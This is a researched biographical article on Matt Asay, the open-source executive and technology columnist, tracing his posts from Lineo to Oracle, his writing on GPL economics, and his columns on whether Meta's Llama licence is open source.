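# Matt Asay's career as an open-source executive and technology columnist

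## Open source as a business and Asay's early career

Matt Asay is an American software executive and columnist who has worked in open-source business since the late 1990s. He worked at Lineo, Novell, Alfresco, Canonical, several start-ups, Adobe, Amazon Web Services and MongoDB before joining Oracle, where he is vice president of product marketing for the developer platform, according to *Matt Asay*, his profile in the online staff directory The Org. Alongside these jobs, he has written about the industry for CNET, The Register, ReadWrite, TechRepublic and InfoWorld.

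### Selling software that anyone may copy

Programmers write software as source code, which programmers can read and edit, and then compile it into object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Conventional vendors sell the object code and keep the source code private. Under an open-source licence, users get both and may use, study, change and redistribute the program. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions for such licences, and approves the licences that meet them. The first condition in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) is free redistribution, which means a licence may not stop anyone from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger package, and may not require a royalty on the sale.

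The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of the Linux operating system, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the GPL, with its source code. This prevents a company from building GPL code into a closed product that it distributes, as it could with code under BSD-style licences, which require little more than credit. A firm that alters GPL code for its own use, without distributing it, does not have to publish anything.

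As Asay (2002) explained in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Market*, a vendor may still sell GPL software, but every buyer may then give away copies, so the vendor is no longer the only supplier. The company therefore has to sell something besides the copy, most often a support subscription that covers fixes, advice and help when the program breaks. Some companies offer a paid edition alongside the free one, with more features, more testing or different licence terms. Others run the software on their own servers and charge for access.

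Alfresco, where Asay spent more than four years, shows how these categories can overlap. Wagner (2005), in *Alfresco Airs Open Source ECM*, reported that its founders were John Newton, a co-founder of the document-management company Documentum, and John Powell, a former chief operating officer of Business Objects. They were building enterprise content management software, which large organisations use to store, index and route their documents. In its launch release of 31 October 2005, *First open source enterprise CMS* (2005), the company offered a free download and promised lower costs than systems designed a decade earlier. Alfresco later sold an Enterprise edition alongside a free Community edition.

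Alfresco first used the Mozilla Public License with an added attribution clause. In February 2007 it moved to the GPL, and in the announcement, *Alfresco expands base with move to GPL*, it predicted that other makers of open-source applications would follow. According to a press report at the time, the free Community edition was moving to the GPL while the Enterprise edition stayed under a commercial licence. On the OSI's licence-discussion mailing list, Matthew Flaschen welcomed the change but called the Enterprise edition illusory, because it was apparently bit-for-bit identical to Community yet Alfresco sold it as better tested or certified. He also quoted a company white paper according to which Alfresco offered no support for Community, paid or otherwise.

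In *Alfresco shifts to GPL*, Asay (2007) replied that the company did sell support for the GPL version and had expressed this badly. He described certification of other companies' applications, an online service and technical support as "the services we wrap around the GPL code". Parts of the white paper were left over from an earlier version. The press report and the reply can both be right, since a copyright owner may offer the same code under two licences. But if Flaschen was right that the files were identical, Enterprise customers were paying for Alfresco's assurance rather than better software. The company kept this distinction between the editions. 451 Research (2008) described Community, by then renamed Labs, as the "unsupported, uncertified version". Today the Enterprise edition is proprietary, and the Community edition is licensed under the LGPL, a variant of the GPL that lets proprietary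 programs link to the code.

### Stanford, Lineo and the GPL paper

Asay came to the open-source business through investment and law. He earned a bachelor's degree in English and political science at Brigham Young University, according to his DevOps.com biography, *Matt Asay*, and a master's at the University of Kent in Canterbury. He then worked for the Japanese trading company Mitsui, where he helped manage an investment in Cobalt, a maker of small Linux servers that Sun Microsystems later bought for $2 billion.

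Sources differ by a year on when Asay started in open source. Canonical (2010) gave 1998 when it announced his appointment as chief operating officer, while his contributor's note in *Open Sources 2.0* (DiBona, Cooper and Stone, 2005) gives 1999. Authors and executives usually supply such details themselves, so neither date has much independent support.

According to The Org, Asay attended Stanford Law School from 1999 to 2002. He spent two of those years studying software licensing, particularly the GPL, under Lawrence Lessig, a professor known for his work on copyright and the internet. He also worked full-time at Lineo, a start-up that sold Linux for "embedded" use in devices such as routers and set-top boxes. He was its director of business development and then general manager for residential gateways, which connect home networks to the internet. According to the note in *Open Sources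 2.0*, he ran a Lineo business until Motorola acquired the company in 2002. This cannot be quite right, because he was at Novell by August of that year and Kingman (2005), in *Open source business conference includes embedded Linux*, wrote that Motorola's subsidiary Metrowerks bought Lineo in December.

In a paper he wrote for Lessig in April 2002, Asay recanted the argument he had made a year earlier in *Linux and the Death of Innovation*, that the GPL stifles new software. He had reasoned that because every derivative work must be open, a company cannot earn a competitive return on GPL code, so fewer developers will write it. He had also argued that volunteers prefer work that builds a reputation, which leaves nobody to write the drivers and compatibility code that make up most of a finished product. Rivals who want to keep their code closed, he had added, must spend money designing around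 the GPL.

Asay now argued that the GPL promotes innovation. He reasoned that because nobody can make the operating system's core proprietary, companies share the cost of maintaining it and put their own money into the applications on top. Software can be copied without limit, so one company's use of the core does not deplete it for the rest, and the "tragedy of the commons", in which users exhaust a shared resource, does not arise. As evidence, he cited Linux's support for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, years before Windows, and what he had seen at Lineo, where Sony, Mitsubishi and other electronics companies were moving products to Linux. He had also become less enthusiastic about BSD-style licences for the core, which he thought allowed closed products to absorb too much.

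The weak point in Asay's argument is the link between an open core and a closed application. He conceded that the GPL "ostensibly" forbids dynamic linking, the joining of separately built programs as they run, when one of them is closed. Companies had read this "no" as "maybe" and then, when the Free Software Foundation, which maintains the licence, did not object, as "yes". Asay was therefore defending the GPL as companies interpreted it, and he wanted the foundation to write that interpretation into the text. He attached a suggested revision by Lineo's Matt Harris. The adoption figures do not prove his case either, since they show that Linux was spreading under the GPL but not that it would have spread more slowly under another licence. Asay also worked for a company that made its money selling Linux.

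The trade site LinuxDevices published the paper in August 2002 under the heading *Linux, the GPL, and a new model for software innovation*, and called Asay a "former Linux naysayer-turned-disciple". The paper drew 317 comments on the programmers' forum Slashdot, in a thread titled *A New Model for Software Innovation*.

### Novell and the Open Source Business Conference

Novell, then best known for its NetWare network operating system, hired Asay to recruit developers, not to work on Linux. The biography with the August 2002 article places him in business development for the Developer Services group, where his job was to enlarge Novell's pool of outside developers, with some hope of nudging the company toward Linux. A profile excerpted in LXer's *Matt Asay introduces Open Source Business Conference* (2004) also describes him as hired to recruit NetWare developers, and lists him as director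 of the Linux Business Office and Open Source Review Board by March 2004. Canonical later described him as a founding member of that office "in 2002". If so, the office must have taken shape in the last months of the year. The Org lists him as a vice president at Novell, but his own byline from November 2004, which is better evidence, gives his title as "Director".

Asay founded the Open Source Business Conference in mid-2003. His essay *Open Source for Capitalists* (2004), published the week before the first conference, describes how it began. Flying home from the LinuxWorld show in San Francisco, he complained to a friend that nobody there had talked about business, and the two of them sketched a speaker list and a budget before they landed. Two more friends joined them, and the group organized the conference in their spare time, without company backing. They hand-picked nearly all the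 speakers, including Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma*. The first conference took place in San Francisco on 16 and 17 March 2004.

Asay argued in the essay that open source could not claim to have won until it paid its core developers' salaries and created sales and marketing jobs around them. He dismissed the view that it would win because it was right, and recalled arguing with Lessig about this in class. Lineo and Novell, he wrote, could not afford to contribute to open source without a measurable return.

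In a March 2010 interview with the Linux Foundation, Asay described how the programme had changed over seven years. The first question had been how anyone would fund open source. Vendors then came to exchange growth strategies, and later the audience widened to companies that wanted to use the software, such as Delta Air Lines. The legal sessions had moved from the risks of open source to practical matters such as checking a company's code before acquiring it.

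Asay gave his own answer to the funding question in *Open Source and the Commodity Urge* (2004), which became a chapter of *Open Sources 2.0*. The byline of the November 2004 draft shows that he was still at Novell while also serving as entrepreneur-in-residence at Thomas Weisel Venture Partners, an investment firm for which he looked for open-source opportunities.

The chapter begins with hardware, which became cheap and interchangeable, shifting profits to software. It argues that open source was then doing the same to software. The people who wrote the code remain scarce, on this account. Anyone may copy a GPL program, but customers prefer to buy support from its developers, so a company that employs them can charge more than one that only copies the code. Asay called this "reputation property". JBoss, which made software for running business applications, employed about 85 per cent of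 its project's developers and sold support. The database company MySQL employed all of its developers and held all the copyrights, so it could sell a closed licence to customers who did not want the GPL's obligations. A third kind of company, such as IBM, kept its main product closed and backed free software that made the product more useful.

Asay's strongest figures came from MySQL, some of them from its own executives. By mid-2004 it had more than 5 million installations and about 5,000 paying customers, or roughly one for every thousand installations. Yet its revenue doubled to $10 million in 2003, and it spent less than a tenth of that on sales and marketing, while most public software companies spent 45 to 50 per cent of theirs. Free downloads took the place of a sales force. In a short undated essay for Linux.com, Asay called distribution the most disruptive near-term strategy available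 to open-source vendors.

Asay himself raised the objection that, if distribution is what counts, a company could give away the object code and keep the source. He cited a Microsoft survey in which about 60 per cent of customers called access to source code critical, but 95 per cent said they would never look at it. He argued that the right to the source has value even when nobody exercises it, because a supplier cannot overcharge for long when customers could take the code to another supplier or repair it in-house. He compared this to hiring a cement contractor, whose price has a ceiling because the householder could in principle pour the cement himself.

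The reply is good on price but harder to reconcile with reputation property, because the more credible customers' threat to leave is, the less the authors can charge for their authorship. As evidence that customers stay, Asay said that no important case of their leaving had yet occurred, though he admitted the history was short.

### Alfresco and the OSI board

Asay was still at Novell on 10 March 2005, when Matusow (2005), a Microsoft manager, blogged about sharing a panel with him. *Open Sources 2.0*, printed that October, describes him as "currently" general manager at Volantis Systems, a mobile-software company, in charge of its business with content providers such as eBay and Disney. But Asay (2010), in *From Alfresco to Canonical*, wrote that Alfresco's founders had taken a chance in late 2005 on "an open-source evangelist at Novell", and did not mention Volantis. He most likely spent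 some months at Volantis between Novell and Alfresco.

Asay was Alfresco's thirteenth employee and its first in the United States. In the Linux Foundation interview, he said he joined because he wanted mentoring as an executive and the chance to help build a fast-growing, profitable company.

At Alfresco, Asay was first general manager of the Americas and then vice president of business development. He wrote that he took the second role "later", and LeBlanc's *Alfresco Gets A New VP of Americas* reported that Bill Robinson took over the region and Asay moved to business development and partnerships. The article is undated, but its mention of a difficult economy suggests 2008 or 2009. Other sources obscure this sequence. Canonical's announcement gives his role as vice president of business development, the DevOps.com biography has him running the Americas, and notes such as Open World Forum's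 *Matt Asay* join the two titles with "and". The press report on the GPL move in February 2007 calls him vice president of marketing, which may be a third title or a reporter's mistake.

Asay also served on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) during the same years. On 8 March 2006, the directors agreed to offer him the seat Chris DiBona had vacated (Open Source Initiative, *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, March 8, 2006*, 2006), and by 12 April he was attending as a director (Open Source Initiative, *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, April 12, 2006*, 2006). He left at the election of 2 April 2008, when the OSI announced his retirement after two years of service (Open Source Initiative, 2008).

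Asay was a director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, when his employer, Alfresco, dropped its attribution clause and adopted the GPL. He told the OSI's mailing list that he had been working toward the change for a year and a half, and thanked its members for helping to "hound" Alfresco into it. He stayed with the company, writing a blog for CNET on the side, until he left for Canonical in February 2010.

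## Executive posts from Canonical to Oracle

Dated company announcements cover Asay's arrival at Canonical in February 2010 and his departure that December. His later career is less well documented. The start-ups that employed him next were small, and the evidence for most of his later posts is an author bio, which publications and conferences usually print as the writer or speaker supplied it.

### Canonical

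On 5 February 2010 Canonical, the commercial sponsor of Ubuntu, announced that Asay had joined as chief operating officer. Ubuntu is a free version of Linux for desktops, laptops and servers. Canonical sold services for it, including support, training and help with migration, and worked with hardware makers to certify their machines. Asay's job was to align the company's operations with its strategy, improve its day-to-day running, and lead marketing and the back office. He succeeded Jane Silber, who was about to become chief executive. She said the company needed someone who knew open source and had long experience of making Linux relevant to businesses.

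Asay stayed ten months. On 8 December, Silber (2010) announced in *Thanks and good luck to Matt Asay* that he would leave on 17 December for a senior business development position at Strobe, an early-stage start-up. She credited him with "aligning strategic goals and operational activities", but the February announcement had used the same words to describe his duties, so her notice is weak evidence of what he did at Canonical.

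Asay said he left because he missed working with customers. In a blog post quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *Matt Asay*, he wrote that he missed "being in the trenches, as I was at Alfresco", and that being chief operating officer was a good experience but not the one he wanted. In an email to ZDNet, which appears in OStatic's *Open Source Leader Matt Asay Leaves COO Position At Canonical* (2010), he said he had not been looking for a job and had not realised he needed to work with customers again until his friend Bryce Roberts told him about Strobe, in which Roberts had invested. Asay then agreed to meet Strobe's founder, Charles Jolley.

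These accounts agree, though all of them come from Asay or his employer. His listed duties also support them. All but marketing were internal, whereas at Alfresco he had run a sales region and then partnerships.

### Strobe and Nodeable

Strobe made technology for mobile apps written in HTML5, the language of web pages, which lets one app run on many kinds of phone, tablet and computer. Jolley had created SproutCore, an open-source framework for building web apps. Its users included NPR and Sports Illustrated. Strobe's service helped developers get their apps running on different devices and into app stores, according to The Next Web's *SproutCore creator and ex-Apple developer's cloud company Strobe joins Facebook* (2011). Asay was senior vice president of business development, according to his bio in The Register, which the blog post *Matt Asay joins Strobe mobile app* (2011) reproduced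 that April.

On 8 November 2011 Jolley announced that Strobe had joined Facebook. Facebook had completed only a "talent acquisition" that included none of Strobe's technology, according to Oreskovic's Reuters report, *Facebook hires mobile tech developer team*. Jolley was joining Facebook's mobile engineering team, but Facebook would not say how many of his colleagues were coming with him. Strobe's website listed 15 people at the time, including managers.

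Two bios from Asay's later years at Amazon Web Services, VentureBeat's *Matt Asay, AWS* and All Things Open's *Matt Asay*, also identify him as Strobe's former interim chief executive. Silber could not have mentioned this in 2010, before Asay started there, and the Register bio of April 2011 gives only the business development title. Reuters still called Jolley chief executive on the day of the Facebook deal. Most likely Asay took over when Jolley left and ran what remained of the company, which had lost its founder but kept its technology. This is inferred from the order of events, and only the bios support the title itself.

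His next employer, Nodeable, was a San Francisco start-up that Dave Rosenberg and Mark Griffin had founded in 2011. Its first product was a tool for developers and system administrators to monitor a company's computer systems. Nodeable then used the same design for StreamReduce, a paid cloud service that analysed data as it arrived and picked out trends and anomalies. According to *Twitter's Open Source Big Data Tool Comes to the Cloud*, the service's analytical engine was Storm, open-source software from a company that Twitter had bought.

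Appcelerator, which made tools for building mobile apps, announced on 7 November 2012 that it was buying Nodeable, according to Solutions Review's *Appcelerator Acquires Nodeable*. Appcelerator wanted Nodeable's StreamReduce technology, which its chief executive, Jeff Haynie, said would be "a foundational component" of its cloud product for large companies, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appcelerator's 4th Acquisition Signals Ambitious Hadoop Plan* (2012). The terms were not public, according to Daily Research News Online's *Appcelerator Buys Analytics Firm Nodeable* (2012).

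### The first spell at MongoDB

By then Asay had probably left for 10gen, the company behind the MongoDB database. Conventional databases store information in tables with predefined columns, but MongoDB stores each record as a document that can have its own structure, which suits data that varies or changes often. Databases that depart from the table model are loosely called "NoSQL". MongoDB was open source, and 10gen sold subscriptions and services around it.

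MongoDB's *10gen Expands Management Team With Five New Executives* announced Asay as vice president of corporate strategy. It described his work as "a mix of business development, evangelism and sales" and listed his journalism among his qualifications. Another of the five, Joe Morrissey, had sold MySQL, an open-source database like MongoDB.

The announcement is undated, but its contents place it in 2012. It calls Max Schireson president, and MongoDB's *10gen Promotes Max Schireson to CEO* announced his promotion to chief executive on 29 January 2013. It also says that 10gen had appointed a vice president of education "earlier this year", and the company's education programme began in 2012, according to MongoDB's *10gen Announces 2012 Company Results* (2013). The announcement could date from the first four weeks of January 2013, but "earlier this year" would be an odd phrase to use so soon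 after New Year. It may even predate 7 November 2012, since it names the buyers of Strobe and of another executive's former company but names none for Nodeable.

Asay gave a later start date. In a post of 14 December 2021 on *Matt Asay*, his author page at MongoDB's blog, he wrote that he had joined in 2013 and worked there "from 2013 to 2014". The announcement is better evidence for the start date because the company wrote it at the time and described him as already at work. Asay's date may be wrong by some months, or he may have been thinking of the company under its present name, which it adopted on 27 August 2013, as MongoDB (2013) announced.

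When he joined, the company's free software had spread much faster than its sales. At the end of 2012 it had more than 500 commercial customers and 3.8 million downloads, or roughly one customer for every 7,600 downloads. Asay had reported one paying customer for every thousand MySQL installations in 2004. The ratios are not strictly comparable, since one user may download a program many times, but both companies depended on the very small fraction of their many users who paid.

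Within about a year and a half, Asay had taken on much of the work the company had first given to two other vice presidents. The hiring announcement had assigned channels and alliances to another newcomer, Ed Albanese, and marketing to Kurt Daniel. On 21 June 2013, SiliconANGLE's *A Perfect Marriage* (2013) gave Asay's title as vice president of business development and corporate strategy. That August, *10 NoSQL, Big Data Partner Questions* (Webster, 2013) described him as in effect the company's "channel chief", responsible for the firms that sold or worked with its product. By March 2014, his bio on a DevOps.com article he wrote listed marketing among his responsibilities, along with business development and corporate strategy.

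His posts on the company blog show what the marketing side involved. In May 2014 he argued that "NoSQL" was a useless category because it covered more than 100 databases with little in common. He wrote that a modern database had to handle growing volumes of data, adapt to new kinds of data, and let users run complicated queries, and that only MongoDB did all three. Four days later he reported that one customer was storing more than a trillion documents. In June he introduced a connector that passed data between MongoDB and Teradata, which sold systems for analysing company records. These posts are sales documents, so his claim that only MongoDB met all three requirements needs other support. The last post from this period appeared on 13 August 2014, which helps to date his time at the company.

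### Adobe, Amazon Web Services and the return to MongoDB

Asay's next known employer was Adobe, which makes Photoshop and marketing software. VentureBeat's bio describes him as Adobe's former head of developer ecosystem, and All Things Open, an open-source conference, says he ran its developer relations team. Developer relations teams attract and keep programmers as users through teaching, events, writing and support. A developer "ecosystem" is the outside programmers and firms that build on a company's products, so the two descriptions probably refer to one job. Neither source gives dates, but he must have held the job at some point between August 2014 and 2020, when All Things Open introduced him as an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

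AWS is Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, storage and software. According to the 2020 bio, Asay was "a principal" at AWS and managed its Open Source Strategy and Marketing team. The Sustain podcast's bio, *Matt Asay*, lists him as head of open source strategy and marketing. He had left by 14 December 2021, when he wrote that he had "recently returned" to MongoDB.

MongoDB had changed a good deal in Asay's absence. By March 2022 it had more than 33,000 customers, according to one of his posts, and since 2016 it had offered Atlas, a paid service in which the company runs the database in the cloud. AWS, Asay's former employer, was an important partner because many customers ran Atlas on it, but it was also a rival because it sold competing databases.

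After his return, he wrote first about partnerships. Redgate's *Most influential in the database community 2022* lists him as vice president of partner marketing, and nearly all his posts on the company blog that year fit that role. In March he wrote about a new agreement with AWS, whose details were confidential. He acknowledged that the two companies competed and had disagreed at times, but called their cooperation the "more compelling" story. He then wrote about Google Cloud and the data company Databricks. In November he reported that Atlas had well over 1,000 customers through AWS's online marketplace, where it had been available with usage-based pricing since the previous December.

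On 22 June 2023 Asay launched the "Love Your Developers" campaign, which celebrated programmers and invited them to share their stories. The staff directory The Org lists him, without dates, as "Vice President of Developer Relations and Partner Marketing". This combined title and the change of subject on the blog suggest that he began in partner marketing and took on developer relations later, perhaps by mid-2023.

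### Oracle and the table of posts

The Org also lists Asay as vice president of product marketing for the developer platform at Oracle, the database and cloud company. It describes his work as helping developers build AI and other applications. The profile was online by April 2026 but does not give his start date.

The directory is weaker evidence than an announcement from Oracle or a current bio in Asay's column would be. It does not place him in any organisation chart, team or office, and the title it gives him at Novell conflicts with his own byline. The Oracle post is plausible after MongoDB, since both jobs involve marketing a database company's products to programmers, but its exact title needs confirmation.

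In the table, "by" and "at least" mark the limits that dated pages set, not known starting or leaving dates.

| Employer | Title | Dates | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Chief operating officer | Announced 5 February 2010; left 17 December 2010 | Company announcements |
| Strobe | Senior vice president of business development; interim chief executive | From about the end of 2010; end date unknown, probably after 8 November 2011 | Company notice for the move; author bios for the titles |
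| Nodeable | Senior vice president of business development | Between Strobe and 10gen, so mostly or wholly in 2012 | 10gen's announcement; author bios |
| 10gen, later MongoDB | Vice president of corporate strategy, then also business development and marketing | 2012 (2013 in Asay's account) to 2014 | Company announcement; press reports; author bios; his own posts |
| Adobe | Head of developer ecosystem | Between August 2014 and 2020 | Author bios |
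| Amazon Web Services | Principal; head of open source strategy and marketing | By 2020, until 2021 at the latest | Author bios |
| MongoDB | Vice president of partner marketing, then developer relations | By December 2021 until at least June 2023 | His own posts; industry list; staff directory |
| Oracle | Vice president of product marketing, developer platform | After June 2023, by April 2026 | Staff directory |

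### Reading the bios against one another

A bio can show that Asay had held a post by the time he supplied the text, and usually where that post came in the order of his jobs. It rarely gives start or end dates, and it cannot show how many people he managed or how well the work went. Earlier jobs also get less space as new ones are added.

This compression accounts for most of the differences in title. His Nodeable title is "senior vice president" in 10gen's announcement but "vice president" in the 2014 DevOps.com bio and in the VentureBeat and All Things Open bios. His Strobe title was likewise "senior vice president" while he worked there and "vice president" afterwards. The later versions lowered his rank, most likely to save space, which is less suspicious than raising it would have been. The versions nearest the time are preferable.

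Sources give more versions of his title for his first spell at MongoDB. TechRadar's *What does the future hold for NoSQL?* lists him as vice president of business strategy, while bios from his AWS years describe his role as "business development, marketing, and community". His duties changed between 2012 and 2014, so some of these titles may date from different months. Others are probably a journalist's shorthand.

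The variants of Asay's AWS title describe different things. "Principal" is a grade of seniority and "head of open source strategy and marketing" is a function, and the 2020 bio includes both. The Org lists him as "Head of Developer Marketing", which could be a later post with a wider audience than open source or the directory's loose summary of the same job. The dated sources don't show which is correct.

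The bios are least informative about how the start-ups ended. They describe Strobe as "acquired by Facebook" and Nodeable as "acquired by Appcelerator", which makes the two sales look alike. But Facebook took on Strobe's staff but not its technology, while Appcelerator bought Nodeable for a product it planned to build on.

Several of the bios are versions of one text, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between independent sources would. TechRepublic's *Matt Asay* and the Sustain podcast's bio share a sentence about "a variety of executive roles with leading mobile and big data software companies". TechRepublic's version names no employer, so it cannot confirm any particular job. The interim post at Strobe appears in two bios, but their lists of jobs are nearly identical, so they are probably not independent sources.

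Old bios also stay online in the present tense. DevOps.com still lists Asay as running marketing at MongoDB, Redgate describes him as "currently" in charge of partner marketing there, and VentureBeat lists him at AWS. In July 2026, Techopedia's *Matt Asay* still listed him as vice president of corporate strategy at 10gen. The company had dropped that name by autumn 2013, so the bio is older than that. These pages do not contradict The Org's entry for Oracle, because each gives the job he held when he supplied the text.

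## Columns from CNET to InfoWorld

Asay wrote for the technology press while holding executive posts, often about the kind of product he was marketing at the time. In *Open source isn’t working for AI*, a July 2022 InfoWorld column, he recalled criticising Google and Yahoo! in 2006 for holding back on open source. He was working for Alfresco in 2006, and while there he wrote The Open Road, a CNET blog on the business of open source.

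### Outlets and dates

By April 2011 Asay was writing for The Register while he handled business development at Strobe. DevOps.com published an article of his in March 2014, when he was responsible for marketing at MongoDB. GigaOM, ReadWrite and Datamation also published his work. The Sustain podcast's *Matt Asay*, a bio from his time at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes him as a "veteran technology columnist" for CNET, ReadWrite and others before giving his job.

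The dates in the table come from known articles or bios, so he may have started earlier or continued later at any of these outlets.

| Outlet | Known dates | Employer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| CNET | During the Alfresco years, which ended in February 2010 | Alfresco |
| The Register | April 2011 | Strobe |
| DevOps.com | March 2014 | MongoDB |
| TechRepublic | January 2017 to June 2022 | Probably Adobe, then AWS and MongoDB |
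| InfoWorld | July 2022 to December 2025 | MongoDB, possibly Oracle by the end |

TechRepublic, a site for IT professionals, published him most often in the years for which dates survive. Many of the headlines state the column's argument. On 11 December 2020, while at AWS, he wrote that security, once an obstacle to open-source adoption, had become a reason for it. In April 2021 he wrote that Mozilla's greatest contribution to the industry was the programming language Rust, not the Firefox browser. Both articles appear on the author page *Matt Asay*.

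Another page of the same archive, *Matt Asay*, lists ten articles between 20 May and 23 June 2022, about two a week, when Asay was also working in partner marketing at MongoDB. They covered databases, cloud computing, how the languages R and Python compare, video tools for developers, and where companies would cut spending in a recession. Most had no obvious connection to his employer.

InfoWorld, whose readers are mainly software developers and their managers, has published Asay's opinion columns since at least July 2022. According to the bio below a column from about the end of 2024, he "runs developer relations at MongoDB". He was therefore still in his second period at the company more than a year after the latest other dated evidence of it, and he moved to Oracle after that.

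### Employers in the columns

Asay's job and subject matched most closely in *Pure Physical Retail May Be Doomed*, an undated article for Entrepreneur. Its summary describes smartphones and apps as the "wrecking ball" of physical shops but also as their possible rescue. Entrepreneur's author page, *Matt Asay*, lists him as vice president of mobile for Adobe Marketing Cloud, a set of tools that businesses use to reach customers online. Retailers who accepted the argument would have had a reason to buy Adobe's tools, though readers could see his job on the author page and take it into account.

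Asay wrote about databases over a longer period. TechRepublic ran a piece of his on MongoDB in January 2017, between his two spells at the company. He published *Non-relational's quiet revolution in databases* on 1 July 2021, while working at AWS, which sold several NoSQL databases. *What MongoDB teaches us about database trends* followed on 8 June 2022, about six months after he returned to MongoDB. Eight days later he advised readers on how to choose a database, with the hint that "boring is good".

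His articles on Oracle's databases and cloud appeared in December 2017 and May 2018, more than six years before he joined Oracle, so he could not have been promoting his employer. He was probably at Adobe then, though he had earlier worked for MongoDB, which competes with Oracle.

Asay's articles on multicloud show how hard it is to infer a motive from a headline. On 9 December 2021 he wrote that customers should not respond to an AWS outage by spreading their systems across several providers ("multicloud"). That advice suited AWS, but five days later he wrote that he had "recently returned" to MongoDB, whose Atlas service ran on several providers' clouds. If he had already changed jobs, the article favoured AWS, his former employer. TechRepublic's author archive, *Matt Asay*, then lists *Having your multicloud cake (and eating it too)* in February 2022 and *The key to getting multicloud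 right* in April. These titles sound friendlier to multicloud and fit MongoDB's business better. However, Asay could have thought multicloud a poor answer to outages and still seen other uses for it, and editors often write the headlines.

He also wrote about his own profession. In March 2022 he offered tips on developer relations, and six days later an article listed in *Matt Asay* suggested that the best marketing to developers might be "anti-marketing". He had run developer relations at Adobe and would do so again at MongoDB, so he knew the subject better than most reporters and also had a professional reputation to build in it.

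Disclosure varied by outlet. InfoWorld's bio names MongoDB and Asay's main previous employers, but it appears at the foot of the column. TechRepublic's general bio names no employer, so a reader who relied on it would not have learned that Asay worked at MongoDB, a company he wrote about. Individual articles may have carried their own disclosures, so the bio alone does not show that he or TechRepublic left readers uninformed. The Org's *Matt Asay* reports that he has advised numerous open-source start-ups but does not name them, so its readers cannot check whether his articles covered those companies.

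Asay had sold subscriptions to software that customers could download free, negotiated with partners, and managed open-source strategy inside a cloud company. He could explain why a vendor changed its licence or courted developers because he had watched such decisions closely. The same experience also gave him a stake in which explanations readers accepted. A columnist who works for a database company can help it without writing anything false, because a column on database trends draws attention to the market where the company competes.

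However, some of his published views differed from his employer's position. In a Q&A for the Technology Innovation Management Review, Asay (2013) said that open source had become self-sustaining since 2008, when many feared that companies would use it without giving back enough code or money. He credited a move to permissive, BSD-style licences such as Apache's, and contributions from web companies such as Facebook. He was then at 10gen, which released MongoDB under the Affero GPL, one of the strictest open-source licences. His support for permissive licences also contrasted with his 2002 defence of the GPL.

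### Openness in AI

In his columns on AI, Asay moved further from debating which open-source licence is best towards questioning whether developers care about the licence at all. He began with the argument he had lost in 2006. When he criticised Google and Yahoo!, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly replied that companies had once shared source code partly because users needed a copy to run the program. A search engine runs on its owner's servers, so users never receive a copy and the GPL does not require the owner to publish modified code. O'Reilly added that for the largest applications sharing was "no longer possible". A search engine's code is of limited use without its data and thousands of machines.

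In the July 2022 column, Asay wrote that he had been "rightly" corrected, and that the same problem was now affecting how people thought about AI. A large AI model depends on its weights, the numerical values that training produces. Someone with only the program code would need the training data and a great deal of computing power to reproduce the weights. He concluded that the industry had to change how it talked about open source and openness in general.

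The comparison with search engines is imperfect because a company can release a model's weights as a file. Meta did this with Llama, its family of language models, which anyone who accepted the licence could download and run. The dispute then moved from whether companies could share AI to what licence terms they could set and still call it open source.

Asay took Meta's side, with reservations, in *The future of open source will be messy*. The column appeared between 28 October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI) released its Open Source AI Definition, and 4 January 2025. He admitted that he had "historically been in this camp" of people who define open source as the OSI does, and conceded that Llama did not meet the OSI's definition. He argued that this mattered little to developers and that the OSI had a weak claim to decide the question for AI.

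Asay argued that developers want software that works and is easy to obtain. Sometimes that means open source, but in the cloud era it has just as often meant a good programming interface and a cheap service. He wrote that AWS took its early lead by offering the most compelling services, not through its record in open source. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, a restriction he called a "meaningless footnote" for 99.99 per cent of developers using the model. He argued that they would keep using Llama, whatever the licence, as long as it helped them build applications quickly.

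Asay wrote that AI had no settled definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) new definition had disappointed some of the organisation's own supporters because it did not require the release of training data. He thought the OSI had already failed to adapt open source, a concept designed for packaged software, to the cloud, which had let large cloud companies take from open source without contributing enough back. Meta, by contrast, had released important projects under terms that met the OSI's standard, including React, a set of tools for building web interfaces, and PyTorch, which researchers use to train AI models. He found it hard to blame Meta for refusing to let the OSI control how the term was used in a field where Meta led.

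In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, an undated statement from after October 2024, the OSI answered that nobody needed the new AI definition to judge Llama, because the licences for the 3.x versions failed the older Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against users (point 5) and restrictions on fields of use (point 6). The OSI also agreed with the Free Software Foundation that the Llama 3.1 licence denied the freedom to use the model for any purpose. It accused Meta of "open washing", or claiming credit for openness without granting the freedoms.

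The better argument about the term is about licences. A licence that excludes some users fails under the old definition, whichever side is right about whether an open-source model must include its training data. Asay's evidence concerns popularity, and a product can be popular with developers without being open source. He himself noted that companies such as Meta and OpenAI wanted the word "open", which suggests that it was worth arguing over.

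The OSI also objected that newer Llama licences excluded people in the European Union. This was a more serious practical restriction than the limit on very large companies, and it is hard to reconcile with Asay's figure of 99.99 per cent. But the OSI overstated the exclusion, which in Llama 3.2 covered only the multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text. People in the EU could still use finished products that contained these models.

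Another objection follows from Asay's own argument in 2004 that the freedom to take code to another supplier keeps prices down even when nobody exercises that freedom. By that reasoning, Meta's licence affected everyone else too when it let Meta decide whether a few giant companies could supply Llama, because those companies are among the best placed to become rival suppliers.

MongoDB, his employer, also had a stake in the question. In October 2018 it had replaced the Affero GPL with its own Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who offers the software as a service to publish the code for the whole service. MongoDB wanted to stop cloud companies from selling its software without contributing, the same complaint Asay made in the column. The OSI never approved the licence and said in 2021 that it was not open source. Redis, whose chief executive Asay quoted as saying that developers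 care most about capability, had also dropped its open-source licence in March 2024.

Asay mentions neither licence change in the column. Readers learn from the bio that he worked for MongoDB and had once sat on the OSI's board, but not that the two organisations had disagreed over who may call software open source. They would have needed that history to see that MongoDB stood to benefit from the position he was defending. The omission does not refute his argument, which people without such a connection also made.

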